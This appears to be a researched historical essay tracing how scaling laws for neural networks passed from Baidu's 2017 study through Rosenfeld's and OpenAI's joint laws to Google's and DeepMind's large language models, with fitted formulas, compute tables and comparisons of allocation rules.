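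The nearest precursor came from Baidu's own laboratory. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a speech recognition paper whose first listed author was Dario Amodei, tested one network of 68 million parameters on growing amounts of audio. The share of words the network got wrong fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of speech to 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000. A poster for the project, Silicon Valley AI Lab's *Deep Speech 2*, described this as an "approximate power law" that cut errors by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. The first tenfold increase cut them by 53% and the second by 39%, whereas an exact power law would have cut them by the same percentage each time. A fixed network running out of capacity would produce this slowdown, and the 2017 study was designed to avoid it by searching for the best network for each amount of data.

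Gregory Diamos is an author of both papers, so the 2017 study is better understood as Baidu following up its own observation than as a new discovery.

### Links to OpenAI and Google

Neither of the groups that published joint laws in data and model size in 2019 and 2020 discovered the underlying pattern independently. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, called the Baidu study the most relevant earlier work. They objected that it did not predict the error of a particular network, and that Baidu had to search through many large networks to produce its curves, at "prohibitive" cost. Kaplan and colleagues described the 2017 and 2019 Baidu papers together as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature".

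OpenAI had a more direct connection to Baidu. Its 2020 scaling paper had ten authors, at least two of whom had worked in the laboratory that first measured the pattern at this scale. One was Amodei, who moved to OpenAI from Baidu by way of Google and is the paper's last listed author, credited with guidance throughout the project. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled noticing at Baidu that speech models kept improving with more data, larger networks and longer training. The 2015 table of errors against hours of audio supports the part about data, and he had seen the pattern before Baidu's 2017 scaling paper existed. Another was Rewon Child, who had co-written the 2017 Baidu speech paper that supplied one of the designs Hestness and colleagues tested.

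Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou worked on both the Baidu study and Google's October 2019 paper on its T5 language models, so Google also had people who knew the idea before its later work on scaling. Compared with the Bell Labs case, where there is no sign of contact, the work at Baidu, OpenAI and Google forms one line of research, carried between companies partly by the people who moved.

### Why nobody raced

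Baidu publicized its finding in an announcement for general readers, which ETF Trends republished, and Hestness later presented the results to industry. The announcement's emphasis did not help the case for spending heavily on scaling. In it, Baidu proposed scaling as a supplement to the search for better designs and stressed that real models learn more slowly than theory suggests.

The computing writer Adrian Colyer reviewed the study in March 2018, in a blog post also titled *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*. Colyer called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies, and recommended using it to forecast the return on collecting more data and to test designs at small scale before scaling them up. He did not mention building an enormous language model. He originally wrote that more data puts a company on an "exponential path of improvement", but changed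 this after a reader pointed out that a power law with a small exponent is not exponential. The paper therefore reached interested and capable people within months, and they took from it advice on data budgets.

A developer who believed the whole paper could reasonably have decided to spend its money on something other than scaling. The curves were steep for speech and images, but more data for those tasks mostly meant paying people to label it. Text was free, but language had the flattest curve, and Hestness and colleagues valued language models mainly as components of speech recognition and translation systems.

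Baidu's own conduct is the best evidence that knowing the curve was not enough. No competitor knew the result better, and by 2019 Baidu's researchers had estimated the size of the model they wanted and designed a way to train it at a week per pass through the data, which would have been affordable. Yet Baidu did not announce a language model of that size before GPT-3 came out. Part of the reason was technical, since recurrent networks are much harder than Transformers to spread over thousands of chips. Model designs improved and confidence in scaling grew during the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

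Still, nobody in 2017 could have said what a language model with a much lower loss would be able to do. Even in January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open question whether further falls in loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. GPT-3's results four months later showed that they did.

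## Rosenfeld and OpenAI, 2019–2020: two joint laws four months apart

Baidu's curves could not predict how a particular network would perform on a particular dataset. In September 2019 Rosenfeld and colleagues, four academics based mainly at MIT, Harvard and York University in Toronto, published a formula that gives the error for any combination of network size and amount of data. OpenAI published a formula with the same two inputs in January 2020, making the two papers the most similar pair in the scaling literature.

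### Deriving the first joint law

Rosenfeld and colleagues used nine datasets. Six contained labelled images, from 5,640 photographs of textures to the 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet, and three contained English text, the largest being 100 million words of Wikipedia. They halved each dataset five or six times and quartered each network's parameter count six or seven times, mostly by narrowing its layers. Training at every combination of dataset size and network size took at least 42 runs per dataset. The largest networks had about 45 million parameters. They trained one design, a Transformer, on the Wikipedia text at sizes from about 10,000 to 41 million parameters.

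They kept settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the same at every scale. This let them reuse a small network's settings for a large one without retuning, but settings that suit one size may not suit another.

Two patterns appeared on nearly every dataset. With the data fixed, error fell as a power law in the number of parameters and then levelled off, at a height that depended on how much data there was. With the network fixed, error fell as a power law in the amount of data and then levelled off, at a height that depended on the size of the network:

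error ≈ b/N^β + (a level set by D)

error ≈ a/D^α + (a level set by N)

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. (Rosenfeld and colleagues write m for the size of the network and n for the data.) Now let the network grow without limit. By the first pattern, the error settles at the level set by D. By the second, the error of an enormous network is a/D^α plus some constant c that more data cannot remove. The level set by D must therefore be a/D^α + c, and putting that into the first line gives the joint law:

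error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

The first term is the error from having too little data, and the second is the error from having too small a network. If the data term is much larger, doubling the size of the network barely reduces the total error.

This derivation assumes that a and α are the same for every network size, and b and β for every dataset size. The two patterns don't guarantee that, so the formula had to be justified by how well it fit the data. Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which reworks the 2019 paper, reports that the mean relative error of the fit was under 2%.

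The three-term sum grows without limit as the network or dataset shrinks, but a real network does no worse than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used error = g × E/√(E² + η²), where E is the sum, g is the error from guessing, and η is a fitted constant. The error is close to g when E is much larger than η, and proportional to E, as in the three-term law, when E is much smaller than η.

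The constant c is somewhat suspect. Its published values imply that the ImageNet networks could never get below about 19% error, but Google's EfficientNet, which used a different design, had already reached about 16% in May 2019. For the Wikipedia Transformer, the implied minimum loss is about 3.2 per word, while Hestness and colleagues were aiming for 2.48 on a different text. These limits belonged to particular designs and datasets. A manager who mistook them for limits on neural networks in general would have concluded that further scaling would help little.

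### Predicting large runs from small ones

The joint law was most useful for extrapolation. In one test, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it to 20 small ImageNet runs, each with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters and at most 1/8 of the images, then predicted the error of six larger runs. The relative error of the predictions averaged 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. Each run made the same number of passes through its data, so the 20 small runs together would have taken roughly 2% of the compute of a single full-size run. Predictions were more accurate in a similar test on the Wikipedia text, where the relative error averaged 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

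Whether a 5% error is acceptable depends on the decision. Under OpenAI's scaling exponent for compute, lowering a language model's loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times the compute, so a forecast that is off by 5% could misjudge the compute needed to reach a target loss almost threefold. An error of 1.7% corresponds to about 40% more or less compute, which a planner could tolerate.

The method predicted poorly on the three smallest image datasets when it was fitted to networks trained on the smallest portions of the data, because those networks did little better than guess. A developer with more data would not have had this problem. From September 2019, such a developer could have trained a few dozen small networks, fitted the formula to the results and predicted the error of a large one, without relying on any of the published constants.

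### OpenAI's three laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured Transformer language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest was more than 30 times the size of the largest network in the earlier academic study. Their dataset held about 16 billion words (23 billion tokens) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, some 160 times as many words as the Wikipedia set. They reported three separate laws, one for each factor that can limit a model's performance.

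| What limits the model | Fitted law for the loss | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute (C), well spent | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The law for compute counts it in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

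For the first law, OpenAI trained models of many sizes on all the text until they had nearly stopped improving. For the second, it trained one model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text, ending each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For the third, it overlaid the learning curves of all the models and took the lowest loss any model reached for each amount of compute.

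The compute law is the one that someone with a budget needs most, and nobody had published one for language models before. A careful reader in 2019 could have worked out a rough exponent from Baidu's results, but those came from recurrent networks, so the reader had no good reason to trust it for large Transformers.

OpenAI's paper also found that the shape of a Transformer hardly mattered once the number of parameters was fixed. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with the 48 narrower layers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Recurrent networks like those Baidu had used did as well as Transformers on words near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. A developer who meant to scale up could therefore skip the search for a better shape and start with a Transformer.

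Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer models out of the fits, along with the largest models that had not finished improving, and reported that including them changed the constants only slightly. They acknowledged that they had no theory of why the laws held, and so could not know where the laws would fail. The paper showed rivals a straight line over a very long range, but they had to decide for themselves how far to extend it.

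### Two formulas for one surface

OpenAI also fitted a single law for size and data together:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

Kaplan and colleagues chose this form to meet three requirements. First, changing how text is split into tokens should multiply the loss by a constant. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited. Third, when D is very large, the effect of limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D, as statistical noise usually does. They admitted that the third requirement had much weaker justification than the other two.

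For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all 23 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.31, less than 3% above the 2.25 it gives for unlimited text. With only a tenth as much text, the loss rises to about 2.60, or 15% above the unlimited-text figure. Cutting the data raises the loss only slightly until the second term in the brackets is close in size to the first, and much more after that.

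Rosenfeld and colleagues found exponents of 0.56 for parameters and 0.74 for data on the Wikipedia text, while OpenAI found 0.076 and 0.095. Most of the gap comes from the constant c. Over a limited range, a curve that drops quickly towards 3.2 can look much like one that drops slowly towards zero, but fitting it the first way produces a far larger exponent. A competitor who combined the exponent from one paper with the formula from the other would have got meaningless predictions.

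The ratio of the two exponents is easier to compare, because it determines how much more data a larger model needs so that neither data nor model size holds back the other. In OpenAI's law the data should grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the text. The Wikipedia fit gives N^0.76, a close match for two groups that used different formulas, texts and model sizes, though partly luck. The same calculation for the academics' two smaller text collections gives powers of 0.42 and 0.22, and a reader in 2019 could not have known which of the three values to believe.

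### How to divide a budget

OpenAI's paper is best known for its advice on how to allocate compute, but it was not the first to publish such advice. In June 2019, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019), a preprint by a mathematician at Georgia Tech, pointed out that developers were training language models on the same text dozens of times when they could collect more text from the web. Komatsuzaki then trained Transformers of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on a single GPU and compared their learning curves after adjusting for the compute used per step. The smallest model did best in short runs, the middle one in longer runs, and the largest in the longest.

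Komatsuzaki estimated from the crossing points that the best ratio lay between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and suggested aiming for about 5. If the ratio stays fixed, the model and the data each grow as the square root of compute. The evidence for a constant ratio was thin, coming from three models on one dataset, but Komatsuzaki was asking the right question. Komatsuzaki also found a power law in the learning curve with an exponent of about −0.067, nearly the same as Baidu's figure for word models. The paper's acknowledgements thank Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote Google's Transformer paper, for feedback.

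Rosenfeld and colleagues also raised the question, in a few lines of their discussion. They noted that compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer could use the joint law to find the combination that reaches a given error with the least compute. They did not do this calculation for any of their datasets, but it is short. With N × D fixed at C, the sum a/D^α + b/N^β is smallest when α times the data term equals β times the network term. The best N then grows as C^(α/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(β/(α+β)). For the Wikipedia text, the exponents are 0.57 for N and 0.43 for D.

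Kaplan and colleagues took another route. Instead of asking how much text a model has available, they asked how long to train it when text is unlimited, and fitted

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where S is the number of training steps and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term depends on the size of the model and the second on how briefly it has trained. A fixed budget buys fewer steps for a larger model, so enlarging the model lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first, hence the advice to stop about 10% above the final loss.

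OpenAI's researchers also had to decide how much text each training step should process. A larger batch makes each adjustment of the parameters more reliable, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text is mostly wasted. They found that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls and does not otherwise depend on the size of the model. Combining these results, they predicted that the best model size should grow with compute, C, as about C^0.71. They measured C^0.73, which leaves the number of training tokens to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 1.7 times as much text per step and only 7% more steps.

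Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this would reach a given loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training until a model is within about 2% of its final loss. That is valuable information for a competitor. But they also found that the exact size matters little, because a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. Someone who had never read the paper but guessed the size reasonably well would have wasted less compute than the 65% figure suggests.

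### The contradiction in the allocation rule

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their joint law conflicted with their rule for allocating compute. By the joint law, avoiding a shortage of data requires text to grow as N^0.74, which under their allocation is C^0.54, but the allocation lets text grow only as about C^0.26. Together the two rules imply that a large enough model would overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general pattern, even if it never saw the same text twice. The researchers concluded that the laws must fail before that point, which they placed very roughly at a trillion parameters, and speculated that it might mark the best performance a Transformer could reach on text.

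There was a less exciting explanation, which was that one of the two fits was wrong. A sceptical reader could have tested this in a few minutes. If each token is used once, D is just C/6N, and the joint law can be minimized directly, as with Rosenfeld's. The best N then grows as C^0.57 and the best D as C^0.43, the same split as the Wikipedia fit gives. OpenAI's own paper thus contained the material for a more balanced allocation than the one it recommended. (DeepMind's measurements of 2022 shifted the balance further towards data.)

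By January 2020, a reader could have drawn several answers from the public literature about how to use ten times the compute. Komatsuzaki and OpenAI stated theirs as rules, while the others follow from the published exponents.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Komatsuzaki | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, Wikipedia text | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
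| Kaplan and colleagues, joint law | 3.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, recommendation | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

The Baidu row is not strictly comparable, because the Baidu team looked for the best model for each dataset regardless of training compute. The table includes it because Kaplan and colleagues made the comparison themselves. The differences are large in practice. With 3 × 10²³ training operations, Komatsuzaki's ratio gives a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, while OpenAI's constants give about 300 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens.

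A rival choosing among these rows would very likely have picked the last, OpenAI's. OpenAI had a record of training large language models and had tested its rule on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, while Komatsuzaki had stopped at 128 million. But of the rules listed, OpenAI's was the furthest from what DeepMind later found.

### What OpenAI wrote about its predecessors

The short related-work section of OpenAI's paper is the best evidence of what the team thought it had added. Kaplan and colleagues credited two papers from 2001, one of them Banko and Brill's, with finding power laws in the amount of data. They named Baidu's two papers as the closest to their own, but noted that Baidu had found that data should grow faster than the model, whereas OpenAI found that it should grow more slowly.

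Both findings can be true because the two groups asked different questions. Baidu asked which model size was best for a given amount of text. The best size for its word models grew as about D^0.68, where D is the amount of text, so a model eight times larger was the best choice only with about 21 times as much text, when the smaller model had become a handicap. OpenAI's researchers asked how much text a given model needs before the shortage of text affects its results less than random variation between training runs does. For a model eight times larger, the answer was about five times as much. OpenAI's paper reports the disagreement without explaining it, so a rival who read both papers would have had to work out the reason alone.

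The OpenAI researchers acknowledged "some parallels" between their allocation and Komatsuzaki's but didn't mention that the two recommend quite different models. They mentioned Rosenfeld and colleagues twice. The main text describes "very recent work" that fits a similar formula in model size and data. A footnote to the sentence about Baidu says that "after this work was completed," Rosenfeld's paper "also appeared", with similar predictions about loss.

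The two mentions cite the same paper, which the reference list enters twice, as 2019a and 2019b. Both entries give the same title, the same four authors and the same preprint, which went online in the last days of September 2019. The footnote can therefore only mean this paper, and it amounts to a claim that OpenAI had completed its work by then, about four months before publishing.

The claim that the work was already "completed" reflects well on OpenAI, so it needs checking. "Completed" could mean that the experiments were finished, or only that the main conclusions were settled. The writing continued until at least October 2019, since the reference list includes Google's paper on its T5 language models from that month. The results section also cites another Google paper from the end of September. Four months would also have been enough for a well-equipped laboratory to add a joint fit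 after seeing another group's.

Even so, the claim is probably true. The two formulas have different shapes and came from different reasoning. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues considered a more symmetrical formula which, with one exponent set to 1, is Rosenfeld's without the constant c. They rejected it because it did not shrink as 1/D and needed an extra parameter. People borrowing the idea would more naturally have borrowed the formula too, though the footnote could be read as a sign that they had seen the other paper. The joint law is also a small part of what OpenAI published. The three separate laws don't depend on it, and neither does the allocation, which came from the law for training steps.

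Rosenfeld's thesis gives a slightly different account of the order. In it, Rosenfeld writes that OpenAI presented "very similar results" in language modelling "following our work", and confirmed them at a much larger scale. "Following" can mean either "after" or "because of", and Rosenfeld offers no evidence that one group influenced the other. The acknowledgements give little evidence either way. Rosenfeld and colleagues thanked mostly MIT researchers, and nobody whom OpenAI's team thanked.

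Even if neither group learned from the other, both drew on Baidu's 2017 study, much as Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus. Their agreement therefore shows only what well-prepared readers of that study would find. Four academics found the joint law less than two years after the study, using networks of modest size, which is fairly strong evidence that the law would have become public even without OpenAI.

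The twin discovery is weaker evidence about OpenAI's competitors. Rosenfeld's group could not have trained a model with billions of parameters, and had a different purpose. In the thesis, Rosenfeld complains that the cost of deep learning concentrates research in organizations with large resources, and presents scaling laws as a way to replace expensive trial and error. The thesis doesn't suggest that the next step should be a model a hundred times larger. The twin discovery proves that the formula was available to Google, but not that anyone with a budget there had noticed it.

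### What was already public in January 2020

Of the four things a scaling paper can tell a competitor, predictability was thoroughly public before OpenAI's paper appeared. Commitment was not public, and the exponents and the allocation were public only in part, from small models and in forms that were hard to reconcile.

| What a rival could learn | Public by the end of 2019 | New in OpenAI's paper |
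|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Error falls smoothly with data (Baidu) and with size and data together (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | The same pattern in Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, on 23 billion tokens |
| Exponents | About −0.066 for language models against data (Baidu); figures for one small Transformer in a different formula | Exponents and constants for size, data and compute in large Transformers |
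| Best allocation | About 5 tokens per parameter, from three small models (Komatsuzaki) | A rule tested over a wide range of sizes, though DeepMind later corrected it |
| Commitment | Nothing specific | A hint |

The second column makes the work left for a reader look smaller than it was. The information was scattered over papers about speech recognition, chip design, image labelling and a GPU-sized experiment in Georgia, none of which set out a plan for building a large language model. OpenAI's paper put everything in one place, in the same units, for the type of model that developers were about to use. A capable team could have assembled the same results, but it would have had to think the work worthwhile and train its own models to fill the gaps.

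The row on commitment is nearly empty because Kaplan and colleagues were cautious about what would come next. They wrote that larger models would keep improving, and that "big models may be more important than big data". They recommended more research on spreading a model across many chips. A laboratory planning a very large model would recommend this, but so would one that only found the question interesting. They described the point where their laws must fail, at about 10,000 petaflop-days, as "many orders of magnitude away" from the models they had studied. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had used more than a third of that compute in training.

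## Google and DeepMind before 2022: what they had measured, believed and built

OpenAI's paper of January 2020 mattered most to readers who could afford to act on it, and few could do so as easily as Google and DeepMind. Alphabet owned both, and both trained their models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. People who say that these laboratories "already knew" about scaling may mean that their researchers had measured error falling with scale, that they believed the fall would continue well past the range they had measured, or that managers had paid for a model that made sense only if it did. Google had done much of the measuring by the end of 2019, but how it allocated its computing budget suggests that its language teams were not working from a formula like OpenAI's.

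### Google's measurements, 2017 to 2019

Google published its first large measurement five months before Baidu's. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained image networks on 300 million labelled pictures, about 250 times as many as in the standard ImageNet training set, and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million. They then adapted the networks to other tasks, such as finding the objects in a photograph, and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of training pictures.

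As with Banko and Brill's curves, a power law might have fitted just as well. The measurement was also rough. One training run took two months on 50 GPUs, so the team stopped after four of a planned ten passes through the images. They also used training settings developed for datasets of about a million images. Sun and colleagues thought that, for both reasons, their figures understated the value of data.

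Even so, a manager could easily have found the result discouraging, because using 250 times as many images raised the score on a standard object-detection test only from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. Sun and colleagues concluded that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data". Other researchers they consulted generally expected more data to help, but by shrinking amounts. So in 2017 some people at Google had a curve and expected it to continue, but with modest returns.

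They also found that larger networks benefited more from the extra pictures. A 50-layer network gained 1.9 points on the detection test, and a 152-layer network gained 3. Google's image researchers continued this work, and by June 2021, when *Scaling Vision Transformers* appeared, they had a collection of nearly 3 billion images.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the October 2019 paper on Google's T5 models, was the closest the company came before 2020 to OpenAI's question in language. Two of the paper's authors had worked on the Baidu study. The T5 team asked how best to use four times as much compute. They tried training on more text, training a larger model, and training several models and combining their answers. All three helped, but a larger model trained for fewer steps often beat a smaller one trained on more data.

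Three months later OpenAI recommended the same thing and gave exponents for it. The T5 team had tried only a fourfold increase and judged the results by scores on tasks such as answering questions, without fitting a formula. A reader at Google could learn from the T5 results which choice to favor, but not by how much.

The same paper contains something close to a scaling curve. The team trained models of five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens each. Their tests included SuperGLUE, a collection of hard reading tasks scored out of 100, so subtracting a model's score from 100 gives the points it missed.

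| Parameters | Points missed on SuperGLUE | Fall from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 36.7 | |
| 220 million | 23.8 | 35% |
| 770 million | 17.7 | 26% |
| 3 billion | 13.6 | 23% |
| 11 billion | 11.1 | 18% |

Each model is nearly four times the size of the one before, and the drops shrink from step to step, so the trend is not a power law. But anyone could have used it to make a reasonable guess about the next size up.

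SuperGLUE gave little reason to build a larger model, though, because the largest T5 already scored 88.9, close to the human score of 89.8. Other results in the paper made scale look less important. Giving an earlier, smaller model 30 times as much text raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.9. Changing the training method, with model size and amount of text held fixed, raised it again to 75.6. The T5 team called it "unsurprising but important" that larger models tend to do better, and expected cheaper hardware to keep scaling attractive. But they wrote this in a discussion of the inconvenience of large models, and went on to ask for research into cheaper ones.

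### Meena: a large budget and a small model

OpenAI's scaling paper came out on 23 January 2020. Five days later, Google published *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, a paper on a chatbot called Meena. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) thought Meena showed that a neural network could hold a good conversation if its developers made it bigger and gave it more data, without adding hand-built components.

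Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues paid people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They compared these ratings with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Across many versions of the model, perplexity accounted for about 93% of the variation in the ratings. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72% on the combined rating, and people scored 86%. The team thought lowering perplexity further might bring a human-level score within reach, but cautioned that the trend might not continue.

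The Meena result provided evidence, missing from OpenAI's paper, that a lower loss makes a model more useful, at least for conversation. OpenAI's paper gave a formula for the compute needed to reach a lower loss, which Google had not published. Someone at Google who read both papers that week would have had most of an argument for building a very large chatbot. In that sense, OpenAI's paper was more useful to Google than to a reader who knew only the scaling curves.

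Google had already shown it would pay for a lot of compute. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a study by Google researchers of how much energy large models use, lists the date and compute of four of the company's large language-model training runs and of OpenAI's GPT-3. The table here adds Gopher, DeepMind's first model on that scale, and PaLM, which Google described in April 2022.

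| Model | When it ran | Parameters | Tokens read per parameter | Compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Google) | September 2019 | 11 billion | about 90 | 0.4 |
| Meena (Google) | December 2019 | 2.6 billion | about 3,800 | 1.1 |
| GShard (Google) | April 2020 | 619 billion, 0.25% active | | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | published May 2020 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion, 0.1% active | | 0.8 |
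| Gopher (DeepMind) | November–December 2020 | 280 billion | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | published April 2022 | 540 billion | 1.4 | about 25 |

Meena used more than a third as much compute as GPT-3, on a model about 1/67 the size. It was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and began to overfit. For that much compute, OpenAI's rule would have given a model of roughly 150 billion parameters, and Komatsuzaki's 2019 ratio about 60 billion. Even DeepMind's later rule, which favours smaller models and more text, would have given about 30 billion.

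OpenAI's formulas also give a rough idea of how much better Meena could have been with the same compute. They predict a loss of about 2.21 for a fully trained model with 2.6 billion parameters, and about 1.86 for a model that used Meena's compute efficiently. The lower loss would raise the typical probability assigned to the correct token from 11% to nearly 16%. OpenAI fitted the formulas to web pages rather than conversations, so the comparison is only illustrative.

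The Meena team had practical reasons for their choice. They used the largest model that would fit in the memory of one TPU core alongside eight training examples, and they had a limited stock of conversations. But a team could work around both limits by splitting the model across chips and adding ordinary text, as GPT-3's developers did. It is hard to believe that a team that had fitted a law for compute would have let one core's memory decide the size of the model, so Meena is fairly good evidence that this team, at least, had no such law.

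### What Google did next

OpenAI's paper had no visible effect on Google's spending for most of 2020. Google trained GShard, a translation model, three months after the paper came out, and the Switch Transformer five months after GPT-3 came out. Both used less compute than Meena had. They were sparse models, which have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token, so they need little compute for their size. Google was pursuing scale in a way meant to avoid the training costs that OpenAI had accepted.

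The energy study presents this saving in computation as an achievement, pointing out that GShard needed about 45 times fewer processor-years than GPT-3. It also cites Kaplan and colleagues for the idea that developers could save power by reconsidering how much accuracy they need. The citation shows that people at Google had read the Kaplan paper by April 2021, though they used it for a different purpose than OpenAI's researchers, who had used the same curves to argue for larger models.

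Neither money nor electricity held Google back. Training GPT-3 took about 1,287 megawatt-hours, which was 0.01% of Google's total energy use in 2019, according to the energy study. Training it on Google's own chips would have used less.

Some people at Google wanted to go much further. The press has reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who also worked on T5, GShard and the Switch Transformer, wrote an internal memo on the importance of large language models. The memo would be good evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence of what the people who set budgets believed, because he may have written it to persuade managers who disagreed. The public knows of the memo only through press reports, so it cannot be used to tell whether Shazeer was relying on a fitted curve or on judgement.

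Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked with language models, gave Rethink Priorities a similar account in 2022. Turc thought Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether doing so would have been a priority. Turc also recalled that managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands, and that Google was sceptical of using them even in its internal products. That scepticism would have given Google less reason to pay for better models. Turc was speaking in hindsight, after leaving Google, but the account fits the dated evidence.

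None of this shows that Google had a fitted scaling law for language models before 2020. The image study has a curve but no power law, the T5 paper compares options without giving a formula, and the Meena paper relates loss to quality but not to scale. Google could still have had one, since a line fitted to a few dozen small runs could easily have gone unpublished. If so, it had no visible effect on the size of Meena, which used the most energy of the Google runs in the energy study.

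Google eventually built very large dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It announced LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2021. The January 2022 LaMDA paper reported that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as Meena. PaLM followed, with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens.

Google's largest language models of 2019 were trained on between 90 and several thousand tokens per parameter, while PaLM was trained on 1.4, close to GPT-3's 1.7. T5 had already given Google some reason to prefer bigger models and shorter training, but not a shift this large. Google's planners most likely took their proportions from OpenAI, either from the scaling paper or by copying the general shape of GPT-3. PaLM's figures don't show which. OpenAI's rule, applied strictly, would have called for a model well over twice as large as PaLM, trained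 on much less text.

If that is right, Google did learn something from OpenAI's publications, and part of what it learned was wrong. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which appeared a week before PaLM's, put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Google must have settled PaLM's design long before then. Although DeepMind was a sister company and three Google employees had helped make Gopher run efficiently, PaLM's proportions give no sign that DeepMind's unpublished finding reached its designers in time to change the run.

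### DeepMind's early start

DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so the best account of how the project began is a later recollection by Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Rethink Priorities that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push".

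Irving's claim that GPT-3 gave DeepMind a push is easier to trust than the claim of an early start, because no dated document confirms the early start and Irving had no obvious reason to invent a competitor's help. Irving also didn't specify whether "GPT-3" meant what people at DeepMind heard before publication, the paper in May 2020, or the excitement that summer, when outsiders began showing what the model could do.

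The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), supports Irving's account of the motive. It describes the development of safe AI as a central reason for the work and lists several proposals for supervising systems that are too capable for a person to check directly. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Irving had worked on debate at OpenAI. A system must be able to follow a debate to take part in one, so these researchers wanted very capable language models for their safety work.

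A team with this motive could start without a scaling law if it believed that larger models follow an argument better and had someone willing to pay. OpenAI's exponents would help it plan, and it could use GPT-3 to justify its budget.

DeepMind was not an independent discoverer, however. According to OpenAI's paper, the scaling work was complete by about the end of September 2019, just before Irving joined DeepMind. No source shows that Irving brought any results along, but someone leaving OpenAI then would very likely have known that colleagues there were betting on scale. DeepMind's paper lists Irving among the six people who designed the model and its training.

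This makes DeepMind's early start weaker evidence of what a laboratory with no ties to OpenAI would have done, but it matters less for the narrower question of what DeepMind learned from the paper. If OpenAI had kept its scaling paper private, Irving would still have been in London, working with people who wanted a large language model. The knowledge that such a project was worth attempting had already passed between the companies, and withholding the paper could not have stopped that.

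### The Gopher run and the year of silence

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. It used 4,096 TPUs in Google's data centre in Georgia, four times as many as Google had used for Meena. By DeepMind's and OpenAI's own figures, training Gopher took twice as many operations as training GPT-3, although DeepMind's figure includes calculations repeated to save memory.

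The run began about six months after the GPT-3 paper. Before it could start, the team had to gather and clean 10.5 terabytes of text, write software to spread one model over four groups of 1,024 chips, and find a way to train with lower-precision numbers. An experienced team could perhaps have done all that from scratch in six months, so the dates alone don't rule out that the work began only after GPT-3. But they fit better with Irving's account, in which some of the work was already under way and GPT-3 helped win support for the full-sized model.

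DeepMind then published nothing about the model for a year. Rethink Priorities estimates that the paper could have come out nine months sooner, and attributes the delay partly to DeepMind wanting to postpone wide access to a powerful model. By early 2021 DeepMind had already trained a better model than GPT-3, but an outsider relying on publications would have concluded that neither of OpenAI's two richest rivals had matched it.

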